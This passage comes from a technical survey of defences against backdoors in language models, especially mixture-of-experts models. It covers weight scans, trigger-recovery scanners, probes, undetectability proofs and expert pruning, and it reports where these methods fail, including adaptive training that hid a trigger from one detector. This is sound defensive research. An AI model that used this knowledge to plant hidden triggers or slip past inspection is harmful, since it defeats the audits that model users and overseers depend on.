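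But the method is narrow. It failed completely on LoRA adapters, small added matrices that people often train instead of the whole model. It caught 11 of 16 backdoors that used a look-alike address, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character. A simple rule-based script reading the same page did almost as well as the language-model reviewer, and the difference was not statistically significant. The same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 main backdoors when it read the results of a low-compute check that runs the inspected model.

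Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the weight difference to look for the trigger instead of the planted behaviour. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular token, the early layers should react to that token differently from before. For each token k, the method takes x(k), the vector that the trusted base model passes to a layer for that token, and measures how strongly the weight change acts on it:

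$$\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{\Delta W \in M} \lVert \Delta W\, x(k) \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

M is a group of weight changes in one layer, and μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement for clean fine-tunes. The second step is essential because the base model makes some tokens prominent in any fine-tune. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Subtracting the clean average leaves what is specific to the suspect model.

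In Khilar's tests of a weight-scanning method on two small dense models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An inspector with one piece of the trigger could then test likely completions. However, an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it, since the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values.

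Both methods compare a suspect model with clean fine-tunes of the same base model. In a mixture-of-experts model, clean fine-tuning would barely change experts that its data rarely activates. A substantial change in one of these experts might then stand out, or the clean fine-tunes might vary too little there to provide a useful baseline. Neither Bulut nor Khilar tested this.

### Looking for unusual weights without a reference

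Zeng and colleagues studied how an inspector can check a model without a clean version to subtract from it. An edited neuron has to override everything else when the trigger appears, which tends to require unusual weights.

Each neuron in the models they edited has three weight vectors. Two of them, g and u, determine when the neuron activates, and the third, w, is what it adds to the output. An AI agent built a detector that computes five features from the neurons in the last feed-forward layer. One adds up the logarithms of the three vectors' lengths and looks for the most extreme neuron,

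$$\max_n \left| z\left( \ln \lVert g_n \rVert + \ln \lVert u_n \rVert + \ln \lVert w_n \rVert \right) \right|$$

where z measures how far a neuron's total is from what is typical in the layer. A related feature ranks the neurons by each length separately and looks for one that is near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

The remaining features describe only the neuron with the longest output vector. They measure that vector's length, how closely it matches the vector of a single token, and how closely g and u point in the same direction. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, combines the five features into one probability that someone edited the model.

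The researchers used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They fitted the classifier on 151 of these and tested it on the other 66 (35 edited and 31 unedited).

| Features used | Edited checkpoints caught | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Combined length of the three vectors | 29 of 35 | 14 of 31 |
| Agreement between the three rankings | 30 of 35 | 10 of 31 |
| Length of the longest output vector | 25 of 35 | 5 of 31 |
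| Match with a single token | 27 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| Direction of g and u | 27 of 35 | 4 of 31 |
| All five | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

The full detector caught 91.4 per cent of the edited checkpoints and flagged 9.7 per cent of the clean ones. With only 31 clean checkpoints, the actual false positive rate could be between about 3 and 25 per cent.

The detection rate may also overstate how well the classifier would work on other models and backdoors. All 114 edited checkpoints came from three dense base models and one method of editing, and many differed only in the settings used to fit the edit, so the classifier was fitted on checkpoints closely related to the ones used to test it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this family of edits. A backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning, like BadMoE's, spreads smaller changes over many weights and might not produce any extreme neuron.

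The researchers also gave each of the 217 checkpoints to two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had up to two hours to examine the weights and could also run the checkpoint. Astra identified 73 per cent of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged only one of the 103 clean ones, but it gave no verdict on the other 102 and never judged any checkpoint clean. Opus correctly cleared 96 of the clean checkpoints but also cleared 47 of the edited ones (41 per cent), so a clean verdict from Opus was weak evidence of safety.

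In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one checkpoint, although its instructions happened to name one of them as an example. When it inspected the unedited version, it mistook an attention sink for tampering. Attention sinks are positions in the text that attract a large share of the model's attention, and normal models often have them.

### How many flags would be right

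A false positive rate of 9.7 per cent is a bigger problem than it may seem, because tampered models are presumably rare. If a share π of models is tampered with, and the detector flags a share t of those and a share f of clean ones, then

$$\Pr[\text{tampered} \mid \text{flagged}] = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

If one model in a set of 1,000 had been edited in the way Zeng and colleagues studied, the detector would probably flag it, but would also flag about 97 of the 999 clean models. Fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. Bulut's method has a lower false positive rate, 2.2 per cent, but at the same rate of tampering, fewer than 4 per cent of its flags would be correct.

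For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector had reached that rate, someone would need to run it on roughly 3,300 clean models without a false alarm.

The detector could still help decide which models to examine more closely. It would narrow 1,000 models to about 98, each about nine times as likely as the average model to have been tampered with. A model hub could run a slower examination on those 98, but the detector's result alone would not be reasonable grounds for accusing their suppliers of planting backdoors.

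### Adapters, larger models and mixtures of experts

Some detectors that examine only LoRA adapters have reportedly achieved perfect results. An adapter stores two narrow matrices whose product is the weight change, so an inspector can compute the exact change without the base model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) used the geometry of these changes and their distribution over different directions to separate all the poisoned adapters from the harmless ones in tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also separated them all in its own collection, using simple measures of the size of the change.

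The second result differs sharply from BadMoE, where the harmful and harmless changes were the same size. The difference may be because Wang and colleagues matched the harmless fine-tuning to the attack. If the poisoned adapters in a collection were trained differently from the clean ones, a detector can succeed by recognising the training procedure. A perfect score within one collection therefore doesn't show how well the detector would work on adapters from other sources.

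Some of these detectors also need many known examples. Khilar cites one that was calibrated on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar also reports that another detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe the same difficulty with size in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a multi-year programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when there was a set of reference models to compare them with. It became much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that behave like backdoors but result from misleading patterns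 in ordinary training data. A detector may therefore correctly find a trigger-like weakness without showing whether anyone planted it.

Sparse models are also harder to inspect because they contain so many separate parts. A test that wrongly flags one expert in 1,000 would flag about 82 of the 82,432 routed experts in a clean copy of Kimi K3. An inspector without a reference would need a far more precise test than any described here to find two altered experts in such a model. Experts that receive little training might also have unusual weights even if nobody has altered them.

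Wang and colleagues' comparison on Mixtral appears to be the only published audit of this kind on a backdoored mixture-of-experts language model. Bulut, Khilar, and Zeng and colleagues all backdoored dense models, and Tanveer's weight comparisons also used dense models.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Some backdoors are provably beyond the reach of any practical detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies

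$$\left| \Pr[D(h) = 1] - \Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] \right| \le \nu$$

where ν is negligible, meaning that it shrinks extremely fast as the security setting, such as the length of the key, increases. In other words, the test gives a positive result almost equally often for honest and backdoored classifiers. An efficient test is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

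Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can be given a backdoor that is hidden from an inspector who can only send inputs to the model. Without the key, the inspector cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different outputs.

They also proved a stronger result for an inspector who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies only to two simple models, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, though cryptographers widely believe that closely related problems are hard.

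*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to some deep networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The difference between the two probabilities is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This bound is 0.1 for hundredfold compression, so the guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses heavily.

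Their backdoor also works differently. It lets its owner turn any input into a distant one that the network treats as nearly the same. Without the secret, finding such a pair is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the earlier work did not guarantee this. In one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key could produce more effective misleading inputs than someone with it.

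Results for more realistic models are weaker or less practical. In 2024, Bogdanov and colleagues described a method that works for some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use, and even the models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the approach to modern networks but only conjectures that detection is infeasible. None of these results shows that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in a mixture-of-experts language model trained in the usual way.

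An attacker who can only poison labelled training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that training on poisoned examples is a way of learning the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the attacker's training procedure can learn the rule from a certain number of examples, a defender can learn it by running the same procedure on as many. Poisoning can't plant a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. The result doesn't show how to discover that a backdoor exists, because the defender needs inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and someone who doesn't know about the backdoor is unlikely to have them.

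The undetectability proofs rule out a scanner that could certify every possible model as clean. A backdoor like BadMoE's can still be found, since comparison with a reference revealed both of its experts. The proofs are about telling a backdoored model from honestly trained models in general, so an inspector who has the original weights can still see that someone changed them.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. As one alternative, they discuss requiring the trainer to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because in their stronger result a dishonest trainer needs to control only those. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training alone. The proof also wouldn't help a customer who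 relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

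## Searching for the trigger and reading internal activity

Someone who has a model's weights can also run the model and record its internal activity. Some methods use this access to search for the trigger without trying every possibility. Others look for activity that changes when the trigger is present. Several of these methods could help a buyer who has no trusted reference to compare the weights with.

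### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model may have memorised the examples used to implant the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that uses this memorisation to narrow the search for the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The model then writes the user's message itself, often producing something close to an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times, varying the randomness of the output. In the backdoored models tested, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the task.

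Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate c in front of a few ordinary prompts P, and computes a score:

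$$L(c) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma\, A(c,p) + \delta\, H(c,p) + \zeta\, B(c,p) \right]$$

A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. The term A is the average attention weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which falls when a trigger forces one reply. If eight next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2.08, but if one token has a probability of 99 per cent and another has 1 per cent, it is 0.06. B measures how likely the model still is to give the reply it gave without the candidate. The other three symbols are fixed weights. The full score also penalises candidates that just make the model stop or repeat one token.

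Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the boiling point of water. The answers should differ. If a candidate changes the answers' average similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

### How far the scanner's results go

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed hateful reply.

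| Model | Backdoored versions | Versions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 |
| OpenHermes 13B | 1 | 1 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it ranked pieces of the planted reply above the trigger. In the other two, the fragments it had collected did not include the trigger. The scanner also detected five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. For these it used a different final test, which checks whether a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

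These are good results for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger. But all 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted reply, so they are not 41 independent tests. With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 23 per cent. Users of the scanner also need some idea of what harm to look for, since a test for identical answers wouldn't reveal insecure code.

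None of the backdoored models was a mixture of experts, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. The procedure doesn't require a dense model, though, and Microsoft expects it to work on most models that generate text one token at a time. With BadMoE, weak memorisation of the trigger could be a bigger obstacle than the architecture. Half of the fine-tuning examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' main test contained the trigger, compared with 1 per cent in BadMoE. A model that has seen a trigger less often may repeat it less often, though nobody appears to have tested this on a backdoored mixture-of-experts model. If someone edits a backdoor directly into a few neurons, there might be no poisoned examples for the model to repeat.

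Many backdoors respond to approximate versions of their trigger, so a search can succeed without finding the exact one. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the planted reply about half the time. One trigger that the scanner found for insecure code worked even though it didn't resemble the original. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted ones could bring out harmful responses. Searching would be harder with models like those in the *Sleeper Agents* study that adversarial training had taught to ignore near misses.

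### Looking for the planted answer

BAIT, another scanner, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. When a model has learned a fixed reply, each token makes the next one almost certain. BAIT therefore looks for sequences that the model predicts with unusual confidence, and a second language model checks whether the recovered text is suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared BAIT with their own scanner on three families of models. BAIT's detection rates were 43, 92 and 77 per cent, and their scanner's were 67, 100 and 83 per cent. BAIT often selected a harmless string that scored higher than the planted one. Its running time also grows with the model's vocabulary size, and it had not finished on the smallest model after 24 hours.

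BAIT also failed to detect BadMoE in tests by Wang and colleagues. This is more concerning than missing insecure code would be, because BadMoE's planted answers are fixed labels and sentences, the kind of target BAIT assumes. BAIT has failed on non-sparse models too. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested it on backdoors triggered by input length, and BAIT found either nothing or an unrelated string.

### Comparing a model's reactions with those of a clean one

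A trigger can also be a situation or a topic, with no fixed wording for a scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for such triggers by training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity. The clean model does not have to be the one the suspect model was made from.

They fine-tune the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal vectors match the suspect's as closely as possible. For a new prompt x, they then add up the remaining differences over the layers:

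$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

where h_l(x) is a model's vector in layer l at the last token of the prompt. The ordinary prompts teach the clean model how the suspect normally processes text, but they contain no examples of the hidden behaviour. The difference should therefore be small on ordinary prompts and large on prompts that trigger the backdoor. It also tends to be large on related prompts, which a tester might well have in a broad test set.

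In the main example, the suspect model answers with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, and a group that mentioned Harry Potter without the obsession scored highest. Another model became romantic when a user was emotionally vulnerable, and prompts about a parent's recent death or a serious diagnosis in the family scored about six standard deviations above the average group. A reviewer could make a good guess at the trigger from such a list.

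The method ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models. However, the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers, which made the task easier than a blind search. They also tried to train a version of the Harry Potter model that would escape detection. In one attempt, the backdoor became much less reliable, working on 48 per cent of triggered prompts, but the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so a reviewer who read only the top ten groups would have missed the backdoor.

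BadMoE would be a difficult case because its trigger is a pair of tokens chosen for how the model routes them, and there may be no related topics to score highly. Haselhorst and colleagues say they don't expect their method to locate arbitrary memorised triggers from ordinary prompts. All their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none was a mixture of experts. In a sparse model, ordinary prompts might train the clean model very little in imitating the suspect's rarely used experts. Text that reached those experts could then score highly even if nobody had altered them.

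Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether the Harry Potter model would repeat training examples that revealed its backdoor. They generated 512 short texts from the model without giving it a question, and only one was related to the planted behaviour. That rate is far below those Bullwinkel and colleagues found, but the check wasn't a full test of their scanner, because it used one sampling setting and none of the scanner's later steps. About 5 per cent of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' work. The trigger also had no fixed wording, so even many leaked examples might not have shared a fragment for the scanner to find.

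The one relevant text was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. When the researchers scored all 512 texts by the difference between the two models, this one ranked second. Free generation could therefore supply texts, and the comparison could pick out the unusual ones.

Knowing the planted behaviour doesn't necessarily make the trigger easy to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a backdoored model to describe its own trigger, which changes the model the inspector wants to examine. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of several approaches, found that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably brought out the backdoor. An inspector may therefore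 have reason to reject a model without being able to identify its backdoor.

### Probes and steering

In 2024, Anthropic published a way to recognise its own sleeper agents at the moment they were about to misbehave. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. One way to build such a probe is to average the vectors from two contrasting sets of texts and subtract:

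$$d = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = d^{\top} h(x)$$

A prompt whose vector points strongly in direction d gets a high score. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes reached AUROCs above 0.99, even with generic contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger.

A probe of this kind can't find a backdoor unless someone supplies the trigger, because it only detects the planted behaviour when that behaviour is about to appear. It is more useful after release, when an attacker may supply the trigger and the operator can block the response. Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be so clear partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. A probe might work less well on a model that became deceptive in some other way.

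In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to stop backdoors by steering, which means pushing a model's vectors in the opposite direction to the one that reveals a backdoor is about to fire. They tested 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a probe direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could filter it out instead. *Ghost Hunt* also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

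### Why detecting a backdoor differs from switching it off

Suppose a trigger raises two numbers in a model's internal vector from 0 to 1, and the later layers use only the second. A probe that reads the first number detects every triggered prompt. But setting that number back to 0 on triggered prompts, or raising it on ordinary ones, doesn't change the answer. The first number is as good as the second for detecting the trigger, even though it plays no part in producing the behaviour.

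Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found the same separation in real models. They studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that have a harmless backdoor, in which one trigger makes the model continue an English prompt in French and another makes it continue in German. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

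$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_{j} f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here b is a constant vector, d_j is the direction of feature j, and f_j(x) is how strongly the feature is active, which is zero for most features on any given token. To measure how well a feature detects the trigger, they used the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where P is the share of the feature's activations that come from triggered prompts, and R is the share of triggered prompts on which it is active. To test for control, they removed features from triggered prompts and added them to ordinary ones.

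One feature in an attention step of the larger model had a perfect F1 score. But adding features from that step to ordinary prompts produced French at most 1 per cent of the time, and removing the selected features from triggered prompts didn't reduce the French. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, gave much more control. Removing selected ones in layer 15 cut French continuations from 82 to 3 per cent, and adding one to ordinary prompts produced French 89 per cent of the time.

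Stopping a behaviour can also require different changes from producing it. Removing features from the same layer cut the rate at which the trigger produced German from 92 per cent to zero, but adding a feature at any of the layers tested produced German on at most 1 per cent of ordinary prompts. The models had seen much less German than French in training, so a single direction may not have been enough to produce German.

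By the last layer, the features mostly reflected an output language that had already been determined. The best French feature in that layer was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but only 19 per cent of its activations came from them, which gives an F1 score of 0.32. When the selected features were removed, the share of French answers rose slightly, from 71 to 77 per cent.

Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers and used them to choose the features. To imitate an inspector who doesn't know the triggers, they trained other autoencoders on text without any. These still yielded features that could turn ordinary prompts into French or German more than 90 per cent of the time. But any model that knows French can be expected to have a feature that produces French, so finding one is not evidence of a backdoor. The researchers still needed examples containing the trigger to learn how it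 reaches such a feature.

BadMoE's planted insult disappeared when Wang and colleagues silenced the two altered experts, so it was easier to switch off than these results might suggest. Silencing an expert removes everything it adds to the residual stream, whereas removing a few features leaves the rest. But the inspector has to know which experts to silence, and activity logs don't help much in finding them.

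### Monitoring expert use and individual inputs

Recording which experts run in a sparse model takes little compute, but it works poorly against BadMoE because the altered experts run fairly rarely even when the trigger is present. In OLMoE, the trigger raised the use of the busier altered expert only from 1.9 to 7.8 per cent of tokens, still below the share it would have if all experts were used equally. This helps explain why usage counts didn't reveal the altered experts even on a set of film reviews that all contained the trigger.

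Real traffic would hide the change much more thoroughly. If a share τ of prompts contains the trigger and prompts are of similar length, the expert's overall usage rate in per cent is

$$u = 1.9\,(1 - \tau) + 7.8\,\tau$$

If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, the rate rises from 1.9 to about 1.906 per cent. Over a million tokens, chance alone would typically move the rate by about 0.014 percentage points, more than twice that rise, even if tokens were independent.

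Examining each input separately avoids this averaging, but Wang and colleagues' input-level audit reached an AUROC of only 0.576, where guessing would give 0.5. A monitor can infer little from routing alone, because ordinary tokens also reach the altered experts.

STRIP, an older method, makes altered copies of an input and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer. Copies of an ordinary input should get varied answers, but if the input contains a trigger that survives the alterations, the copies should keep getting the planted answer. *MetaBackdoor* found that STRIP detected a backdoor triggered by long inputs only when the altered copies were reliably long enough to activate it. Whether STRIP works therefore depends on the form of the trigger, which the operator doesn't know.

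Logs of expert use are much better suited to detecting attacks that change the router. The attack on processing speed described earlier sends nearly every triggered token to a chosen set of experts, and an operator who logged expert use for each request would almost certainly notice this.

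## Removing, bypassing or restoring suspect experts

A defender who can't tell which part of a model is harmful could try removing or bypassing every part that ordinary inputs seldom use. The defender wouldn't have to find the backdoor or its trigger, but this works only if the backdoor is in those parts and the model still performs well without them.

### Pruning dormant neurons, then retraining

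Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested whether deleting neurons could disable backdoors in three networks, which recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Earlier researchers had noticed that triggered inputs activated neurons whose activation was otherwise low. Liu and colleagues ran clean inputs through each network, ranked the neurons in one late layer by average activation, and deleted them one by one, starting with the least active. When accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by about 4 per cent, the backdoor's success rate had dropped from 99 to 0 per cent for faces, from 77 to 13 per cent for speech and from 98 to 35 per cent for traffic signs.

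Pruning failed against a second set of backdoors, which the researchers designed to share neurons with the network's normal behaviour. In the face network, accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23 per cent before the backdoor stopped working. The researchers therefore added a second step, fine-tuning on clean data, which updates the active neurons that pruning leaves in place. Pruning is still needed because fine-tuning barely changes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs.

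| Network | Location of the backdoor | Untreated | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Mostly dormant neurons | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Mostly dormant neurons | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | Mostly dormant neurons | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Faces | Shared neurons | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Shared neurons | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Shared neurons | 90% | 42% | 37% |

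The combined treatment lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The explanation doesn't fit every result, because fine-tuning alone should have disabled the shared speech backdoor, but the backdoor still worked 52 per cent of the time. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) later reported backdoors in image classifiers that kept a success rate of at least 81 per cent after fine-pruning.

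### Pruning the neurons that respond to a trigger

A more recent method selects neurons by how they react to a trigger, however active they are the rest of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* calls it DeCNIP and applies it to backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. DeCNIP first searches for a short string that makes the model react to a harmful request as it does to a harmless one. It then compares each neuron's average activation with the string, A_trig, and without it, A_normal. If both are positive, the neuron counts as critical when

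$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda$$

With thresholds of η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron that rises from 4 to 5.5 is critical, but one that rises from 8 to 9.5 is not. In some weight matrices, a large enough change of sign also counts. DeCNIP then shrinks the weights of the critical neurons, which make up about 0.1 per cent of the total on average. The paper gives the fraction of the original weight that remains as 1 per cent in one place and 10 per cent in another. Very small fractions badly damaged the models' general abilities, and larger ones let the backdoors return.

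Across five dense models and four kinds of attack, DeCNIP reduced the average attack success rate from 65.2 per cent to 2.9 per cent for the strings the search had found, and to 2.5 per cent for the original triggers. The average was 29.9 per cent after a general pruning method and 22.6 per cent after safety fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, the rate was about 1 to 3 per cent on three models but more than 50 per cent on the two Llama models. Models treated with DeCNIP kept about 97 per cent of their benchmark performance.

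Most of the strings were gibberish with no relation to the planted triggers. Similar searches find strings that jailbreak untampered models, so finding one doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. But the treatment also disabled the original triggers, so the neurons it weakened must have mattered to the real backdoors or to refusal in general. The search would need a different goal to find BadMoE's trigger, because that trigger produces a fixed label or insult and has no refusal to overcome. The tests also didn't include any mixture-of-experts models.

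### What ordinary treatments leave behind

Wang and colleagues tried several treatments, designed for dense models, on a Mixtral model in which BadMoE had planted an insult. For comparison, they applied the same treatments to models with three ordinary triggers.

| Treatment | BadMoE success rate | Ordinary triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.5–99% |
| Filtering unusual words out of prompts | 96% | 36.5–67% |
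| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.5% | 76–90% |
| Generic pruning | 85.5% | 11–82% |
| CROW, a form of consistency training | 81.5% | 0–36% |

Even the longer fine-tuning run mentioned earlier left BadMoE's success rate at 92.5 per cent. None of the treatments came close to removing the backdoor, though these results are for one random seed.

Fine-tuning could have even less effect in a sparser model. He, Ding and colleagues point out in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) that the expected number of updates an expert receives is proportional to its usage rate. In 400,000 tokens of training text, an expert used for 0.3 per cent of tokens would learn from about 1,200 of them. An expert used for 12.5 per cent, the share each OLMoE expert would get if tokens were spread evenly, would learn from 50,000.

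### Deleting or avoiding little-used experts

Wang and colleagues also tested two repairs made for sparse models, neither of which requires the trigger or a trusted reference. The first deletes every expert whose usage rate is below 25 per cent in Mixtral or 12.5 per cent in OLMoE. Each threshold is the rate every expert would have if tokens were spread evenly, so this removes all below-average experts, probably more than half of a layer's experts where usage is skewed. The second, rerouting, ranks experts by their usage on 100 clean prompts and stops the router from picking the least used in each layer, 2 of 8 in Mixtral and 8 of 64 in OLMoE. Affected tokens go to the highest-scoring experts that remain.

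| Model and repair | Attack success rate | Helpfulness (1–10) | SAMSum summaries (ROUGE-1) | Amazon product classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, no repair | 100% | 5.89 | 38.2 | 74.8% |
| Mixtral, deletion | 0% | 3.27 | 29.8 | 46.3% |
| Mixtral, rerouting | 18% | 5.30 | 36.0 | 56.3% |
| OLMoE, no repair | 100% | 5.43 | 31.6 | 52.0% |
| OLMoE, deletion | 0% | 2.93 | 5.9 | 24.0% |
| OLMoE, rerouting | 0.5% | 4.47 | 22.1 | 47.0% |

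Deleting suspect experts stopped the attack but left OLMoE almost unable to summarise a dialogue. Rerouting did less harm, though OLMoE still lost nearly a third of its summary score. The difference is probably mainly because rerouting removes far fewer experts. Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to keeping the experts' weights, but an expert that the router can never pick has no more effect than a deleted one.

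A large pool of experts makes rerouting easier. Mixtral's two altered experts account for about 21 per cent of the selections in their layer, so avoiding them disturbs a lot of ordinary processing. In OLMoE, *MoE-Sieve* found that more than a quarter of the experts received less than half the selections they would get if use were even. The eight least used would then account for less than about 6 per cent of selections. Barring eight experts is also more likely to catch both altered ones, since BadMoE doesn't always alter the two least used. A missed expert may explain why the attack partly survived in Mixtral. Silencing both altered experts had stopped the insults completely, so the remaining 18 per cent success rate suggests that at least one was still running.

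Both repairs depend on the defender measuring expert usage on the right texts. In the OLMoE model whose two altered experts were little used on instructions but used most on SAMSum dialogues, a defender who ranked experts by their usage on dialogues would have kept both experts. These repairs would also miss a backdoor in high-usage experts, where Wang and colleagues' attack worked nearly as well as in low-usage ones.

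Wang and colleagues did not retrain the models after removing experts, so they didn't test full fine-pruning. Fine-tuning on clean data might recover some of the lost performance. A simpler change, adjusting how the remaining experts are weighted, might also help. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) removed half of OLMoE's experts and compared two weightings. Keeping the router's original weights gave an average accuracy 3.4 points higher than rescaling them to make up for the missing experts.

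### What compression research says about rarely used experts

Idle experts still take up memory, so engineers have tried to shrink models by deleting some of them. Some of this research suggests that the least used experts can be removed. *PRIME* (2026) classes 24.5 per cent of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B as "near-zero usage". *FN-Prune* (2026) reports that usage predicts the damage from removing an expert fairly well when the pruning is moderate.

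Results on larger models are much less encouraging. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, compared deletion by usage with deletion by a score of their own, REAP:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|} \sum_{t \in X_i} \alpha_i(q_t)\, \lVert E_i(q_t) \rVert$$

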